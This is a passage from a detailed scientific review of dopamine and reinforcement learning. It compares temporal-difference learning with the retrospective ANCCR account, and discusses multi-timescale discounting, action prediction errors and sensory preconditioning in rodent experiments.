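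In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) asked whether dopamine neurons discount delayed rewards at different rates. They trained eight mice with four odours that predicted water after delays of 0.6 to about 9.4 seconds, and analysed the 50 of 78 dopamine neurons that met their criteria for a clear response. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour with the shortest delay, while in others the response fell gradually as the delay grew. The average discount factor was 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

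The group as a whole carried enough information to estimate when the water would come. For the three longer delays, but not the shortest, a model with many discount rates made better estimates than one with a single rate.

These differences may also explain why the value people and animals place on a delayed reward usually drops quickly at first and then more slowly, rather than by a constant fraction per second as TD learning assumes. Averaging the two learners in the example above gives a similar pattern, with drops of 30%, 24% and 19% in the first, second and third seconds. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) had already shown that a model built from many small learners with different discount factors discounts this way as a whole. In the mice, the constant-fraction rule fitted single neurons better than a rule in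 which discounting slows over time.

Masset's group also analysed the dopamine ramps of 90 neurons from mice in a virtual corridor. In the earlier example of a rat running towards food, value rose from 0.81 to 0.9 to 1, and a discount factor of 0.9 gave no errors. A neuron that discounts the same values by 0.95 has errors of 0.045 and then 0.05, so its activity ramps up. With a factor of 0.8, the errors are −0.09 and −0.1, and the activity ramps down. In the corridor, 53 neurons ramped up and 32 ramped down.

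Forty-three neurons were recorded in both experiments, and their discount factors in the two had a correlation of 0.45. The two estimates came from very different responses, a burst at an odour and a slow ramp, so even this modest correlation is hard to explain unless a neuron's discount rate is at least partly a lasting property of the cell.

The calculation for the corridor assumed that all the neurons used the same values and differed only in how they discounted them. In distributional learning, each neuron has its own predictor. Masset and colleagues got similar results when they assumed separate predictors, so their data do not show which arrangement the brain uses.

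Neurons with different discount rates may also serve different brain regions. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals between presumed dopamine neurons* found that, in monkeys, the signals of neurons deeper and nearer the middle of the midbrain reflected later rewards than those of neurons higher up and further out. Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reported a similar gradient across the striatum in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*. If each region uses only its own discount rate, the brain might never combine these rates to work out when a reward is due.

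Sousa and colleagues studied reward size and timing together. Their mice learned one odour that predicted a varying amount of water and four that predicted the same amount after 0, 1.5, 3 or 6 seconds. After correcting for each neuron's estimated discount rate, the researchers found that neurons with higher reversal points also responded more strongly to the odour for the varying reward. According to Sousa, less than half a second of activity after an odour was then enough to estimate how much water might come and when. Dabney's group had recovered the distribution of reward sizes only from responses to the reward itself, which come too late to help an animal plan for it.

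The neurons' discount rates also changed with experience. When the experimenters stopped using the odour with the longest delay, the neurons began to discount more steeply, which would help them distinguish between the shorter delays that remained. Removing the shortest delay should have had the opposite effect, but the change was too small to be statistically significant.

The samples of dopamine neurons in these experiments are small. In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, 29 of the 43 neurons came from just two mice. Five of the neurons appeared to value later rewards more than immediate ones, which Sousa attributed to testing too few delays. The striatum study had far more neurons, but it measured predictions rather than dopamine errors.

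### Do the mice use it?

Scientists can recover a distribution from an animal's neurons even if the animal does not use it. The mice in the striatum experiment licked equally for fixed and varying rewards, and Sousa's thesis states that the direct relevance of distributional codes to behaviour is unknown.

Some of Sousa's results suggest a connection between the code and behaviour. On trials when mice began licking early, the neurons' responses to the odour indicated an earlier reward. After a run of larger rewards, the responses indicated a larger reward but not a different time. In contrast, Masset and colleagues found no relationship between the neurons' discount rates and those inferred from the mice's licking. The findings are compatible because Sousa's compares trials and Masset's compares neurons, but neither shows that the code caused the behaviour.

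A mouse might benefit from representing a distribution of rewards even if it ignores risk. C51 chose its moves by the average of its distribution, and its advantage seems to have come from a richer description of the game. Lowet's group looked for a similar benefit and found that odours were harder to identify from neural activity on the side without normal dopamine, mainly because fixed-reward odours were confused with varying-reward ones. That could reflect only a loss of information about spread, so it is weak evidence that representing a distribution improves perception in general.

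Dabney and colleagues proposed a more direct experiment in 2020. If experimenters activated only the optimistic dopamine neurons during learning, the animal should learn a different distribution and change its attitude to risk. None of the three 2025 papers reports this experiment. Lowet's group switched neurons in the striatum on and off, but did so while the mice were using what they had already learned.

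### A match that people went looking for

The engineers developed distributional learning to improve game play, without drawing on mouse recordings. Their method had a predecessor in machine learning, a 2010 paper by Tetsuro Morimura and co-workers on estimating the distribution of future rewards. The Harvard experiments, in turn, were not designed to find a distributional code. Uchida's laboratory had published results from the recordings in 2015 and 2016, before C51 existed.

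The search for the match was not independent of the machine-learning work. Will Dabney co-wrote both 2017 papers and, according to the 2020 paper, conceived the project that compared the method with mouse neurons. Five of the 2020 paper's seven authors worked at DeepMind. The group already knew which pattern they wanted to find, whereas earlier researchers had recorded the variety among neurons for years without thinking of a distribution. This does not make the pattern false, and the group tested several rival explanations, but a search for one particular match is more likely to succeed than a comparison of the brain with every method that improves game play.

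The later studies are not separate discoveries either. Margarida Sousa recalls in Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025) that her project began after she saw a talk by Matthew Botvinick, one of the DeepMind authors. Uchida is an author of the 2020 paper and of two of the three from 2025, so the mouse evidence depends heavily on one laboratory. The work on discount rates began somewhat differently. AlphaGalileo's *An algorithm reveals how our brain is motivated* reports that Alexandre Pouget developed a purely mathematical algorithm, which the Harvard researchers then applied to their data. But Kurth-Nelson and Redish had published their many-learner model sixteen years earlier to try to explain how animals discount.

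Neuroscientists had some of the parts of distributional learning before 2017 as well. They knew that D1 and D2 neurons respond differently to positive and negative errors, and in 2016 John Mikhael and Rafal Bogacz published a model of how the brain might learn the uncertainty of rewards. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* describes a model of this kind, in which the D1 and D2 pathways together learn the average reward and the spread of rewards. The DeepMind researchers may not have drawn on this work, but the idea was not new to neuroscience when they brought it there.

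The stronger reason not to treat the two cases as fully independent is that distributional learning is a small change to TD learning. Neurons are never identical, so a brain that already used TD learning would probably contain some predictors that learned more from good surprises and some that learned more from bad ones. If each received its own error signal, together they would come to represent a distribution without further evolutionary change. The engineers also started from TD learning. Their success therefore suggests that the step from an average to a distribution is small, but it is weak evidence about how hard TD learning was to find.

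## The rival account in which animals learn by looking back

Someone who feels sick after eating at a new restaurant will probably think back over the day, blame the restaurant and avoid it from then on. Vijay Mohan Namboodiri uses this example to explain the idea behind ANCCR in *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, an essay for the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. The diner fell ill, looked for a cause and only then formed a prediction about the restaurant, so there was no earlier prediction about it that could turn out wrong.

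In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a mathematical model and tested it against TD learning in mice. They measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, where the evidence for a TD error had seemed strongest. If they are right, dopamine resembles a TD error only in the simple tasks that most researchers had used, and premise 1 fails even in this region.

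### From the reward back to the cue

In ANCCR, every cue leaves a memory trace that fades with time. When something meaningful happens, such as a reward, the learner checks which cues still have a strong trace. It compares each trace with that cue's average trace over all times, which is the strength expected by chance.

The calculation is easier to follow with counts instead of fading traces. Suppose a light comes on 36 times in an hour, a reward always follows within ten seconds, and there are no other rewards. An animal that looks back ten seconds from a reward always finds a light. If it looked back from a random moment, it would find one about a tenth of the time. The difference, 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, measures how much more often the light precedes reward than it would by chance.

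To act on this, the animal needs to know how often reward follows the light, which is a different quantity. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(reward | light) = P(light | reward) × P(reward) / P(light)

P(light | reward) is the share of rewards that came after a light, and the last two terms are the overall rates of rewards and lights. Here every reward came after a light and the two rates are equal, so the answer is 1. If only a tenth of the lights led to reward, every reward would still come after a light, but rewards would be a tenth as common as lights, so the answer would be 0.1.

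The model subtracts chance from the forward measure too, which again gives 0.9, and takes a weighted average of the forward and backward results. Once this average passes a threshold, the animal treats the light as a cause of reward. The light itself then counts as meaningful, so the animal starts to look for the light's causes. Finally, the model adjusts each event's score by subtracting whatever earlier cues explain. Dopamine signals the adjusted score, which indicates whether an event is worth tracing to a cause.

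The table shows the scores for a reward the animal already knows, with the TD errors for comparison.

| | Light | Reward | Missing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCCR, before learning | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ANCCR, after learning | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| TD error, after learning | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Before learning, nothing explains the reward, so it has its full score of 1. Afterwards, the light explains 0.9 of it. If the reward then fails to come, nothing offsets the 0.9 credited to the light, so the score is negative. Jeong and colleagues got the same pattern from simulations of the full model. The simulations also reproduced blocking and the undoing of blocking by dopamine stimulation. Blocking occurs in the model because a new sound earns no credit for a reward that the light already explains. So those experiments, which seemed to support TD learning, do not distinguish between the two accounts.

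TD learning also looks back, in a sense. Uchida points out in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* that a TD error at the time of reward corrects the values of earlier situations. The two models differ more in what the animal stores and when it learns. A TD learner stores expected reward and updates it at every moment, while an ANCCR learner stores how often cues came before rewards and updates this only when something meaningful happens.

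### Eleven tests in mice

Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests on which the two models disagreed. The results favoured ANCCR in all of them.

| Test | Prediction of standard TD models | Result for dopamine |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained mice get sugar water at random times | Response to sugar falls slightly with experience | Rose in all eight mice |
| The same, comparing short and long waits | Larger response after a short wait | Larger after a long wait |
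| A sound comes three seconds before sugar | Response to the sound develops together with licking | Developed well before licking |
| The delay grows from three to nine seconds | Response to the sound shrinks | No significant change |
| The same | A dip when sugar used to come | No dip |
| Sugar stops coming | Response to the sound disappears along with licking | Remained after licking stopped |
| Extra sugar comes between trials | No change in response to the sound | Fell faster than when sugar stopped |
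| A second sound interrupts the wait for sugar | A dip at the second sound | A small burst |
| Mice learn about one sound | Response moves back through the delay | No such movement |
| Two sounds in a row lead to sugar | Response to the later sound develops first | Both developed together |
| Experimenters suppress dopamine neurons from the second sound until the sugar | No learning about the first sound | All the mice learned |

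The result with untrained mice is among the hardest for TD learning to explain. A prediction error should be largest for the first drops, when the animal expects nothing. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not have to learn that sugar was good. In ANCCR, the response depends on the remembered rate of sugar, which starts near zero and grows.

The longer delay is a bigger problem for TD learners that discount more steeply. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, six more seconds of waiting should cut the response to the sound by almost half. With 0.53, the figure Campbell and colleagues estimated from their circuit, hardly any response should remain. A TD learner could avoid this drop only by discounting less steeply when delays are long. Sousa's mice did adjust their discounting to the delays they had experienced, so this is possible, but it is an extra assumption.

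Other tests rule out fewer versions of TD learning. A TD learner with a long trace, like the one Pan's group used, would also show little backward movement, and its responses to two successive sounds would develop at nearly the same time. Amo and colleagues did see the movement, so the experiments disagree on that point. The prediction of a dip at the second sound assumes that the learner restarts its clock and forgets the first sound, as simple TD models do. A learner that kept track of both sounds would not predict less sugar.

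### Free rewards and announced rewards

Jeong and colleagues' test with extra sugar is a form of contingency degradation, in which experimenters keep pairing a cue with reward but also give rewards at other times. The cue then makes less difference to whether reward comes. Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, trained rats with two cues, each followed by a different food, then also began giving one of the foods without a cue. The rats then responded less to the cue for that food. ANCCR can explain the dopamine signals in this experiment because it keeps a separate record for each pair of cue and reward.

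Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, added a control that separates the models. They trained 30 mice with two odours. Odour A came on 40% of trials and led to water 75% of the time. Odour B came on 20% of trials and never led to water. The remaining 40% of trials were empty. Then one group began to receive free water on three quarters of the empty trials. A second group got the same extra water, but a new odour, C, came before it. A third group continued as before.

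Mice that received free water licked less after odour A, and their dopamine response to the odour fell. Mice that received announced water licked as much as before, and their dopamine response fell much less.

ANCCR has trouble explaining this difference because the relevant averages are the same in both groups. The share of water that followed odour A fell from all to half, whether or not odour C announced the rest. The forward conversion also gives the same result for both groups. Water now came on 60% of trials and odour A on 40%, so the chance of water after A is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4, or 0.75. Qian and colleagues tried about 21,000 combinations of ANCCR's settings, and none reproduced the results.

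A TD learner can distinguish the groups if it assigns a value to the gap between trials. The error at odour A is the value of A minus the value of the gap just before it, and free water raises the gap's value. Announced water raises it less, because the mouse must still wait for the water after odour C appears. The simplified example below halves the value of water that comes after an odour, and during the gap it also halves the value of whatever the next trial brings. It leaves out rewards on later trials.

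| | Value of odour A | Value of the gap | Error at odour A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.30 |
| Free extra water | 0.375 | 0.225 | 0.15 |
| Announced extra water | 0.375 | 0.15 | 0.225 |

The result depends heavily on how the learner represents the gap. In the early dopamine models, the chain of moments ends when the reward is due, and Qian and colleagues found that this predicts no change in either group. If the chain continues through the gap, the learner in effect has a perfect clock, and the response falls in both groups. Treating the whole gap as a single state gives the right order, but matching the size of the effect requires steeper discounting than other experiments have found. Microstimuli, overlapping signals that grow weaker and more spread out as time passes after a cue, did not reproduce the result with any settings.

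The version that worked best has two states for the gap between trials, an early one in which nothing is about to happen and a late one in which the next trial could start at any moment. The mouse cannot observe which state it is in, so it holds a belief, a probability for each state, and the probability of the late state grows as it waits. This model also explains why mice in the free-water group stopped licking after odour B, then gradually began again as the next trial approached. A model with a single state for the gap would not explain why licking recovered.

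A commentary in the same journal, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concluded that the findings reaffirm the TD account against recent challenges.

### Can an animal erase a memory by looking back?

The ANCCR group replied in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) that mice may come to treat odours A and C as alike because both lead to water. Announced water would then still follow "an odour that means water", which would protect the response to A. Qian's mice learned about odour C unusually fast, which fits this explanation. But ANCCR does not produce the effect by itself, so its supporters had to add an assumption after seeing the data.

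Their new experiments are a stronger challenge to TD learning. When a cue stops leading to reward, animals stop responding to it, but they relearn quickly if the reward returns, so some memory must survive. In ANCCR, it survives because the learner updates the link between cue and reward only when a reward occurs. Erasing the memory therefore requires giving the reward *without* the cue.

Jeong and colleagues trained mice with two tones, each followed by sugar half the time. One group then heard tone A repeatedly without sugar. A second group also heard tone A without sugar, but these trials were mixed with others in which tone B still led to sugar. When sugar followed tone A again, the first group relearned the link within a few trials. The second group took about as long as it had the first time, and 40% of those mice never relearned it. But when the experimenters suppressed dopamine neurons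 during the sugar that followed tone B, mice kept their memory of tone A.

TD learning could explain surviving memories if animals infer a hidden change of situation, such as "the tone no longer works here", and store new values for it without overwriting the old ones. An early model of this, published by Redish and co-workers in 2007, predicted the difference between the two groups but not the effect of suppressing dopamine neurons. Jeong's group therefore trained more mice with tone A alone until they stopped responding, and only on later days gave them sugar after tone B. By then, according to such models, the mice should have preserved the old memory, but they still relearned tone A slowly, as ANCCR predicts.

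Jeong and colleagues also cite an experiment by Burwell and co-workers, who removed the dopamine dip that occurs when an expected reward doesn't come. The animals stopped responding to the cue sooner. Under TD learning, the dip lowers the cue's value, so removing it should have made them keep responding for longer.

### Learning in proportion to the time between rewards

Most versions of TD learning use a fixed learning rate chosen by the modeller. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that the rate in mice depends on the time between rewards. They played a quarter-second tone and gave the mice sugar water one second after it ended, with a different gap between trials for each group.

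| Average gap between trials | Trials before mice licked at the tone | Approximate total training time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 100 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 101 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 85 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 89 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

Mice needed about the same total time to learn with gaps between trials of anywhere from 30 seconds to ten minutes, however many pairings that time contained. Leaving out nine of every ten trials did not change the total time. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after about 36 trials with one-minute gaps and 3.6 with ten-minute gaps. The rule did not hold for one-hour gaps, where it predicted learning after 1.3 trials.

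Burke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice given only six trials a day, a minute apart, learned slowly, so having fewer rewards each day did not by itself explain the fast learning. Keeping these slow learners in the apparatus for another 55 minutes did not help them. Adding distracting tones every minute to the ten-minute schedule did not slow learning.

In all these groups, longer gaps between rewards also meant longer gaps between tones. To separate the two, the experimenters played the tone every minute but gave sugar after only half the tones. These mice learned after about 45 rewards, half as many as mice that got sugar after every tone. So the time between rewards mattered, rather than the time between tones.

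ANCCR explains this through its use of Bayes' rule. The learner updates the overall rates of cues and rewards continuously, but updates the link between them only at rewards. The conversion makes sense only if both cover the same stretch of the past, so each reward has to do all the updating for the time since the last one:

learning per reward ≈ α₀ × time since the last reward

α₀ is the rate at which the learner updates its overall averages. In the version that fitted the mice best, α₀ was 0.0002 per second, so each reward should close about 1% of the gap between the old estimate and the new evidence when rewards are a minute apart, and about 12% when they are ten minutes apart. The exact formula levels off for very long intervals, because an estimate cannot move more than the whole way, and this may be part of the reason why the rule broke down at an hour.

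Burke and colleagues fitted the TD model that uses microstimuli, which can assign value to the gap. Whatever its settings, the model needed more total time to learn when trials were further apart. When they made its learning rate grow with the interval between rewards, it fitted behaviour much better but still got the dopamine responses wrong. They consider this change arbitrary, since a TD learner updates its values at every moment and there is no particular reason to scale those updates by the time between rewards.

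The finding is damaging to any TD model with a fixed learning rate. It is weaker evidence on whether dopamine carries a TD error, because the error and the learning rate are separate parts of the rule. More direct evidence about the error comes from mice that got sugar half the time. Their response to the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip at missing sugar appeared only after about 107. In standard TD models, missing sugar should cause a dip as soon as the tone has gained value. Burke and colleagues allow that a TD model might fit if it learned that the reward was coming before it learned when.

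One objection is that mice might mentally replay each pairing during the long gaps, which would give them extra practice. Burke and colleagues reply that the distracting tones should then have disrupted learning, because the mice would have replayed those too. They add that if mice replay mainly rewarded events, replay may be how the brain looks back.

*Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* proposes another account based on timing, in which animals learn in proportion to how much information a cue gives about when reward will come. In one of its experiments, mice could earn rewards except while a tone was playing, and dopamine changed sharply when the tone began and ended. TD learning also predicts these changes, since the tone lowers expected reward and its end restores it. Burke's results with half-rewarded mice are hard to explain with theories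 of this type, which predict that skipping rewards should not reduce the number of rewards needed for learning.

### Ramps and the length of memory

The spacing of trials also affects dopamine ramps. In ANCCR, the memory trace should fade quickly when events come often and slowly when they are rare. Suppose a tone rises in pitch for eight seconds before a reward. If the trace fades quickly, only the last few pitches still have a strong trace when the reward comes, so they get more credit than the earlier ones and dopamine ramps up. If the trace fades slowly, the start of the tone gets most of the credit, and dopamine bursts at the start instead of ramping up.

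*Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* tested this in nine mice by shortening the average gap between trials from 55 seconds to 8. Ramps appeared on the first day with the short gap, but only if the pitch changed during the tone. With the long gap, the burst at the start of the tone was larger and there was no ramp. Even from one trial to the next, a longer gap led to a weaker ramp. The results were the same in a second group of mice that had the short gap first, and in mice running down a virtual corridor. The rival account less easily explains an earlier finding that ramps weaken with practice in some navigation tasks, although the gap stays the same.

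The TD explanation based on an animal's uncertainty about where it is would need another reason for the gap to matter. Jeong and colleagues reported that their model, ANCCR, reproduced the results from the teleporting mice, but Uchida's group examined the signals the model's code produced and found that they did not match those results.

### Can TD learning be wrong?

Namboodiri argues more broadly in The Transmitter that no result seems able to refute TD learning. A modeller who gets a wrong prediction can always divide the animal's experience into different states and try again. One version explains dopamine ramps and another explains delayed rewards, but Namboodiri knows of no single version that explains everything. Some colleagues replied that TD learning is a way of thinking and was never meant to be falsifiable. Namboodiri worries that the field will then credit TD learning as a whole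 whenever one version succeeds, without counting any version's failure against it.

Qian's study could be an example of this. The team tried several representations of the gap, and the one that fitted best was designed for that task. So they had small recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one moment to the next, learn a representation by training them to predict reward using TD errors. The networks received only the odours and the water, with no information about early and late states. They still reproduced the main results, and their internal activity came to resemble the beliefs in the hand-made model. They also learned to represent odours A and C almost identically, a similarity that Jeong's group later had to add to ANCCR.

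A network that learns its own states leaves the modeller much less room to adjust the theory afterwards, so it can fail an experimental test. Jeong and colleagues tested the same kind of network on their memory-erasure task, and it did not reproduce the difference in relearning between their first two groups. This counts against that network and its way of learning states, though another might do better. Qian and colleagues say that a brain could not learn by their training method, which works through data in batches.

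Uchida compares TD learning to the ideal gas law, which no real gas obeys exactly but which is still useful. In The Transmitter, Uchida recommends testing properties that all versions of TD learning share, as the teleport experiment did. This answers Namboodiri better than the gas law comparison does, because such a test could have contradicted TD learning. ANCCR is adjustable too. It has 12 settings, and Uchida notes that it needs additional assumptions to explain why dopamine dips further when a more likely reward doesn't come.

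### What remains of premise 1

If the match holds only for some state representations, then "the brain uses TD learning" is at most a partial description of how animals learn. The TD rule specifies how to correct a value once the learner has divided its experience into states, but not how to make that division. The explanation of the results in Qian's mice depended mostly on how the states were defined. Someone who knew only Sutton's formula could not have predicted whether free water would weaken the response to odour A.

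This narrows the convergence between evolution and engineering. Both may have found a short rule for correcting predictions, but engineers would still have to discover how the brain builds the representation that the rule needs. Results that depend less on the choice of states, such as those from teleportation and the hardwired circuit, therefore deserve more weight as evidence for the premise.

The memory-erasure and spacing results are the best reasons to doubt even this narrower claim, since no TD model tested so far explains both. If ANCCR or something like it is correct, Sutton and Barto's rule matched dopamine only because early experiments used tasks in which different rules give similar signals. Some overlap with engineering would remain, because ANCCR updates its estimate of how often a cue precedes reward by moving it part of the way towards each new observation, much as Widrow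 and Hoff's rule does. But that rule lacks bootstrapping, the step that made TD learning new.

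## Dopamine signals that do not carry value

According to both TD learning and ANCCR, dopamine mainly drives learning about reward. Other experiments have found dopamine signals that track an animal's movements, or associations between sights and sounds that are not followed by reward. Most of these signals still resemble prediction errors. Whether they strengthen the parallel with engineering depends on how much of the TD rule a signal must share to count as a match.

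### Habits from repetition alone

Many computational models explain habits by stored value. In these models, a rat that has often got food by pressing a lever keeps pressing because the lever's value changes only slowly. In *Habits without values* (2019), Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed a simpler model, in which an animal forms a habit just by repeating an action. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out in a related book chapter that early psychologists, including William James and Edward Thorndike, thought of habits in much the same way.

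A learner of this kind needs an error about actions instead of rewards:

action prediction error = a − A(s)

new A(s) = old A(s) + ε × action prediction error

Here a is 1 for the action the animal takes and 0 for any other. A(s) is how strongly the animal's habits predict that action in situation s, and ε is the learning rate. Suppose a mouse goes left every time it hears a high tone but finds water there only every other time. In the table, habit strength and value both start at 0.5, and both learning rates are 0.2.

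| Trial | Water | Action prediction error | Habit strength afterwards | Reward prediction error | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | No | 0.40 | 0.68 | −0.60 | 0.48 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 4 | No | 0.26 | 0.80 | −0.58 | 0.47 |

The value goes up and down with the water. The habit gets stronger on every trial, because its formula has no term for reward.

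Bogacz (2020), in *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, proposed that some dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors, while those that supply the habit system signal action prediction errors.

### A movement signal in the tail of the striatum

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found a signal like this in mice. A mouse put its nose into a central hole and heard half a second of short, overlapping tones. Water was in a hole on one side if most of the tones were high, and on the other side if most were low.

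The mice needed the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, to do this well. When the experimenters destroyed this region before training, mice learned more slowly and never became as accurate. Destroying only the dopamine neurons that supply it had a similar effect.

Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse set off towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. It rose even when the experimenters left out the sound, and it did not respond to the same sounds while the mouse was wandering around. The size of the signal depended on how predictable the movement was, so it reflected more than movement alone. The table compares this signal with dopamine in the lower striatum, which behaved like a reward prediction error.

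| Change in the task | Dopamine in the tail, at the movement | Dopamine in the lower striatum |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse learns the task | Falls | Response to the sound grows, after an early dip |
| The mouse made the same choice the last time it heard this sound | Smaller | Larger |
| White noise replaces a familiar sound | Larger | Smaller |
| The mouse gets three times the usual water, or none | No significant change | Changes with the reward |
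| One side starts to give three times as much water | No significant change | Changes with the expected reward |

Changes in the mice's speed and turning angle explained little of the fall during learning. The last two rows are the main evidence that the signal does not carry value, but they depend partly on which mice Greenstreet's group included. The group left out eight mice whose recordings showed responses to reward, because earlier studies had found none in the tail. Microscopy showed that the optical fibre had missed the tail in six of these mice. The group left out the other two only because of their response to reward.

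Greenstreet and colleagues then stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain as mice made their choice, on trials when the sound indicated the opposite side. Over the session, the mice chose the side opposite the stimulation more and more often. They were no more likely to choose it on the stimulated trials themselves, so the stimulation was not directly pushing them there. Stimulation at the time of the outcome, rather than the choice, had no effect, and mice did not seek out a place where they received stimulation. These results answer an objection to the earlier unblocking experiments, in which the stimulation may have been an extra reward.

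The natural signal seemed to work the same way. After a larger dopamine response, mice were more likely to repeat their choice and to follow a path more like their previous one.

Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum responds to threats such as loud sounds and puffs of air, and have proposed that it signals errors in predicting threat. Greenstreet and colleagues saw responses to threat in the same mice that showed the action signal. They suspect that two types of dopamine neuron supply the tail of the striatum, but they could not distinguish the two in their recordings.

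### Copying a system that learns from reward

In simulations by Greenstreet's group, a learner with only the action prediction error kept choosing left and right at random, because it repeated whatever it had done before and had no way to discover which action was right. A learner with only a reward prediction error learned the task, and one with both errors learned it faster. Once reward had made the correct choice common, the habit system began to repeat it.

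In the simulation, Greenstreet's group let the associations learned from reward fade once there was little left to learn from reward, and the habit system's copy of them then controlled behaviour. The mice showed a similar change. Silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, and began to affect choices consistently only after the mice chose correctly more than about 65% of the time.

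Engineers had used both parts of this arrangement. The action prediction error has the same form as Widrow and Hoff's 1960 rule, except that the correct answer comes from the animal's own behaviour. Widrow's pole-balancing controller likewise learned by copying a teacher. In 2015, researchers at DeepMind described "policy distillation", which trains one network to copy another that has learned from reward.

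Copying may make a skill more stable, because a few unlucky trials will not undo it. In monkeys, associations that depend on the matching part of the striatum can last more than 100 days without any reward. But Greenstreet's group did not run the standard test for a habit, which is whether an animal keeps performing an action after it stops wanting the reward. Some evidence comes from a study of practised action sequences in people, *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, which used computational modelling to conclude that habits grew with the number of repetitions alone.

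### Dopamine as a learning rate

An agent can also learn a policy from reward without first learning the value of each situation. Methods that do this by following the slope of expected reward are known as policy-gradient methods, and Ronald Williams published an influential one in 1992. In a simple version, the agent has a preference for each action and changes its preference for the one it has just chosen by

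α × (reward − usual reward) × (1 − p)

where p is the probability it had given that action. Suppose p is 0.6, the usual reward is 0.5 and α is 0.1. A reward of 1 raises the preference by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02, and no reward lowers it by the same amount. The last factor, 1 − p, is an action prediction error. Without the factor for reward, the formula would strengthen whatever the agent did, as in Miller's model of habit.

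Luke Coddington, Sarah Lindo and Joshua Dudman argued in 2023 that mice learn policies directly and that dopamine sets the rate of this learning, α, instead of supplying the error. They filmed the face and body movements of untrained mice as the animals learned that a cue came before a reward. The strength of a mouse's dopamine responses to the first rewards was related to its later behavior, but not to the dopamine response it developed to the cue. If the early responses had been teaching the mice the cue's value, they should also have been related to the later response to the cue.

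Coddington's group also stimulated dopamine neurons at about their natural strength. Several effects contradicted value learning but fit a neural-network model in which dopamine set the learning rate.

Extra dopamine can have opposite effects depending on whether dopamine sets the learning rate or is the error itself. Suppose other signals in the brain indicate that a mouse is licking too early, with an error of −0.2. At a learning rate of 0.1, its tendency to lick early falls by 0.02. If dopamine sets the rate, enough extra dopamine to double the rate makes the tendency fall by 0.04. If dopamine is the error, extra dopamine should make the mouse lick more.

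Changes in learning rate do not easily explain all the earlier experiments. In the unblocking experiments, the rats already expected the reward, so a higher learning rate may have had no error to multiply. One possible reply is that a rat that expects food can still get better at collecting it. Chang's experiment is a bigger problem. Suppressing dopamine neurons made rats respond less to a cue, but a lower learning rate should only slow a change that is already happening.

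### Learning about neutral events

In 1939, the psychologist W. J. Brogden described what is now called sensory preconditioning, in which learning begins without reward. For example, a rat repeatedly hears a tone and then sees a light, and nothing follows. Later, food follows the light. When the rat next hears the tone, it looks for food, although food has never followed the tone.

When the rat hears the tone and sees the light, neither has any value, so every TD error is zero and a TD learner learns nothing. In Pavlov's black square experiment, by contrast, the metronome already predicted food.

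Melissa Sharpe and co-workers showed in 2017 that dopamine can drive this kind of learning. They used a version of blocking with a neutral event in place of the reward. Stimulating dopamine neurons at the start of that event made the rats learn about the new cue. In another experiment, suppressing the neurons at the transition from one neutral cue to the next prevented the usual learning.

Sceptics suggested that the tone might still gain value later, because the rat may remember it when the light comes before food. Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, tested this by checking whether the cue itself worked as a reward. A cue that had come before food and a cue from second-order conditioning both did, but a preconditioned cue did not. The rats apparently used the tone to work out that food might come, without valuing the tone itself.

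Natural dopamine signals also reflect how predictable a neutral event is. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in 14 rats while cue A came before cue B and cue C before cue D, with no reward. At first, dopamine responded about equally to all four cues. The responses then shrank, which familiarity alone could explain, but they shrank faster for B and D, the cues the rats could predict.

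The experimenters next reversed the order for five other rats, presenting B and D first. The response to these cues returned at once, so familiarity alone could not explain why it had shrunk. For a third group, they swapped the pairs, so that D followed A and B followed C, and the response returned again. The rats had therefore learned which cue would come next, not just that some cue would follow.

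Recordings alone don't show that these responses cause learning. *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships* (Roughley, Marcus and Killcross, 2021) reports that rats learned less about neutral pairings after a drug that blocked either D1 or D2 receptors. But drugs act for much longer than a dopamine burst, so the brain may only need some background dopamine to link neutral events, without an error signal. Sharpe's brief stimulation and suppression are better evidence against this explanation.

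Errors about neutral features also occur when there is a reward. Dudhabhate and Costa describe how dopamine neurons can respond when an animal gets a different reward from the one it expected, even if the two are of similar size. Kahnt and Schoenbaum reviewed work on this question in rats and people and concluded that dopamine carries much richer information than a single value.

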